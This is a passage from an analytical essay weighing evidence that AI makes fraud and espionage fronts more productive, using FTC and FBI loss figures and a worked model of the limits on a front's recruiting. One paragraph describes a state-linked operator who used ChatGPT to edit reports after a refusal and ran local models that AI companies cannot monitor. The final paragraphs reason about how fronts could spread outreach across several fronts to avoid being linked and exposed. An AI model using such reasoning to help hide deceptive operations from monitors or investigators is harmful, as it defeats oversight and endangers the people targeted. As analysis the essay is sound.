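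If AI made deception much more productive, fraud losses should be growing, and they are. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, had counted $12.5 billion the year before. Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion of the 2025 total, up nearly 20%, according to an FTC notice carried by Hays Post (2026). *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) attributes $1 billion of that $3.5 billion to people posing as businesses and $920 million to people posing as government agencies. The FBI's complaint center, IC3, recorded $362.9 million in losses to job fraud.

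The most suggestive numbers are from 2024, when the FTC received about as many reports as in 2023, but the share of people reporting who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more convincing, or people who had lost nothing may have become less likely to report them.

Other things were changing at the same time, and reported losses were already rising before ChatGPT existed. In testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026), an FTC official attributed the growth since 2020 largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. Losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Reports of government impersonation rose 40% in 2025, partly because of texts about unpaid road tolls, a scam in which everyone can be sent the same short message. More than half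 of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, which lets scammers collect money quickly from abroad.

For 2025, the FBI counted complaints that mention AI. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives 22,364 such complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI. The count depends on what victims write, so it misses those who didn't notice that a letter or voice was synthetic. It may also include people who bought a fake investment in AI, even if the scammers didn't use AI to sell it. The FBI kept no such count for 2024, so nobody can tell whether the number is rising. AI-related losses from employment fraud were almost $13 million, but the FBI's examples are fake applicants who deceive employers, not fake employers.

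The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of the cost of AI-enabled fraud is larger than the FBI's but adds no information about AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the estimate as $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor to allow for victims who never report.

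Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't show how much of the victims' losses AI caused, since a scammer with an AI-generated portrait might have done as well with a stolen photograph. Fronts run for espionage barely appear in these statistics, because their targets are paid and so have no financial loss to report.

### Which cases become public

Unlike experiments, public cases almost never count the people who ignored the email. Fraud usually becomes news after somebody has lost money, so the known cases make deception look more successful than it is. In the $129 million case, for instance, most of the attempts probably failed and went unreported.

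Espionage fronts have the opposite problem, because outsiders usually discover one after it makes a mistake. Suppose investigators find and publish 40 of 100 careless fronts and 5 of 100 careful ones. Then 89% of the published cases would be careless, and readers would conclude that most fronts are careless, even though only half are. The Chinese characters on VAG's English website are therefore weak evidence about how good fronts usually are.

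AI companies also find cases by looking at what people type into their models, but they see only part of each operation. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, and only then did OpenAI learn that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. Those reports also mentioned AI models running on the operation's own computers, where AI companies can't monitor them. Czybik and colleagues used such models because they assumed a careful attacker would want secrecy.

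OpenAI calls its evidence on scams "fragmentary" and is usually careful about what it can't verify. But it has a commercial interest in finding that its models add little to crime, and companies that sell protection have the opposite interest.

### When one person has to meet everyone

The gains from AI can also disappear at a later stage that it doesn't speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a front emails 10,000 people, 2% reply, and the front persuades 10% of those to cooperate:

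10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20

If all 20 people persuaded by the emails insist on meeting someone first, and the front has one person who can manage three such relationships, it ends up with three sources. Sending ten times as many emails would persuade 200 people but still produce only three sources.

In the first row of the table, the front has no AI, and its operator can keep up only 30 of the 200 conversations.

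| | Conversations | People persuaded | Sources if each needs a meeting | Sources if none does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person writes the replies | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI writes the replies | 200 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| AI writes the replies and is twice as persuasive | 200 | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| AI writes the replies, and the front sends ten times as many emails | 2,000 | 200 | 3 | 200 |

AI can add sources for this front only if the front doesn't have to meet them in person, in which case AI helps a great deal. An invented researcher who only wants to read drafts can usually avoid meeting. A consultancy that wants secrets from an official may have to meet in person, although a video call might satisfy some of its targets. Hiring a second person who could also manage three relationships would give the front six sources, a bigger gain than any improvement in its emails could bring.

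A front limited to three people can still benefit from more outreach, because it has more people to choose from. If it could tell who was most valuable, the best three of 20 would on average be more valuable than about 90% of the people it could have persuaded, and the best three of 200 more valuable than about 99%.

But more emails mean more chances for somebody to expose the front. If each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, 10,000 emails carry a 63% risk of exposure, and 100,000 emails make it practically certain. The operators could instead divide the 100,000 emails among ten separate fronts, and about four would survive. AI makes the ten websites and ten sets of staff cheap, but investigators can still connect the fronts if they share a server, as FDD did with Wavemax and RiverMerge.
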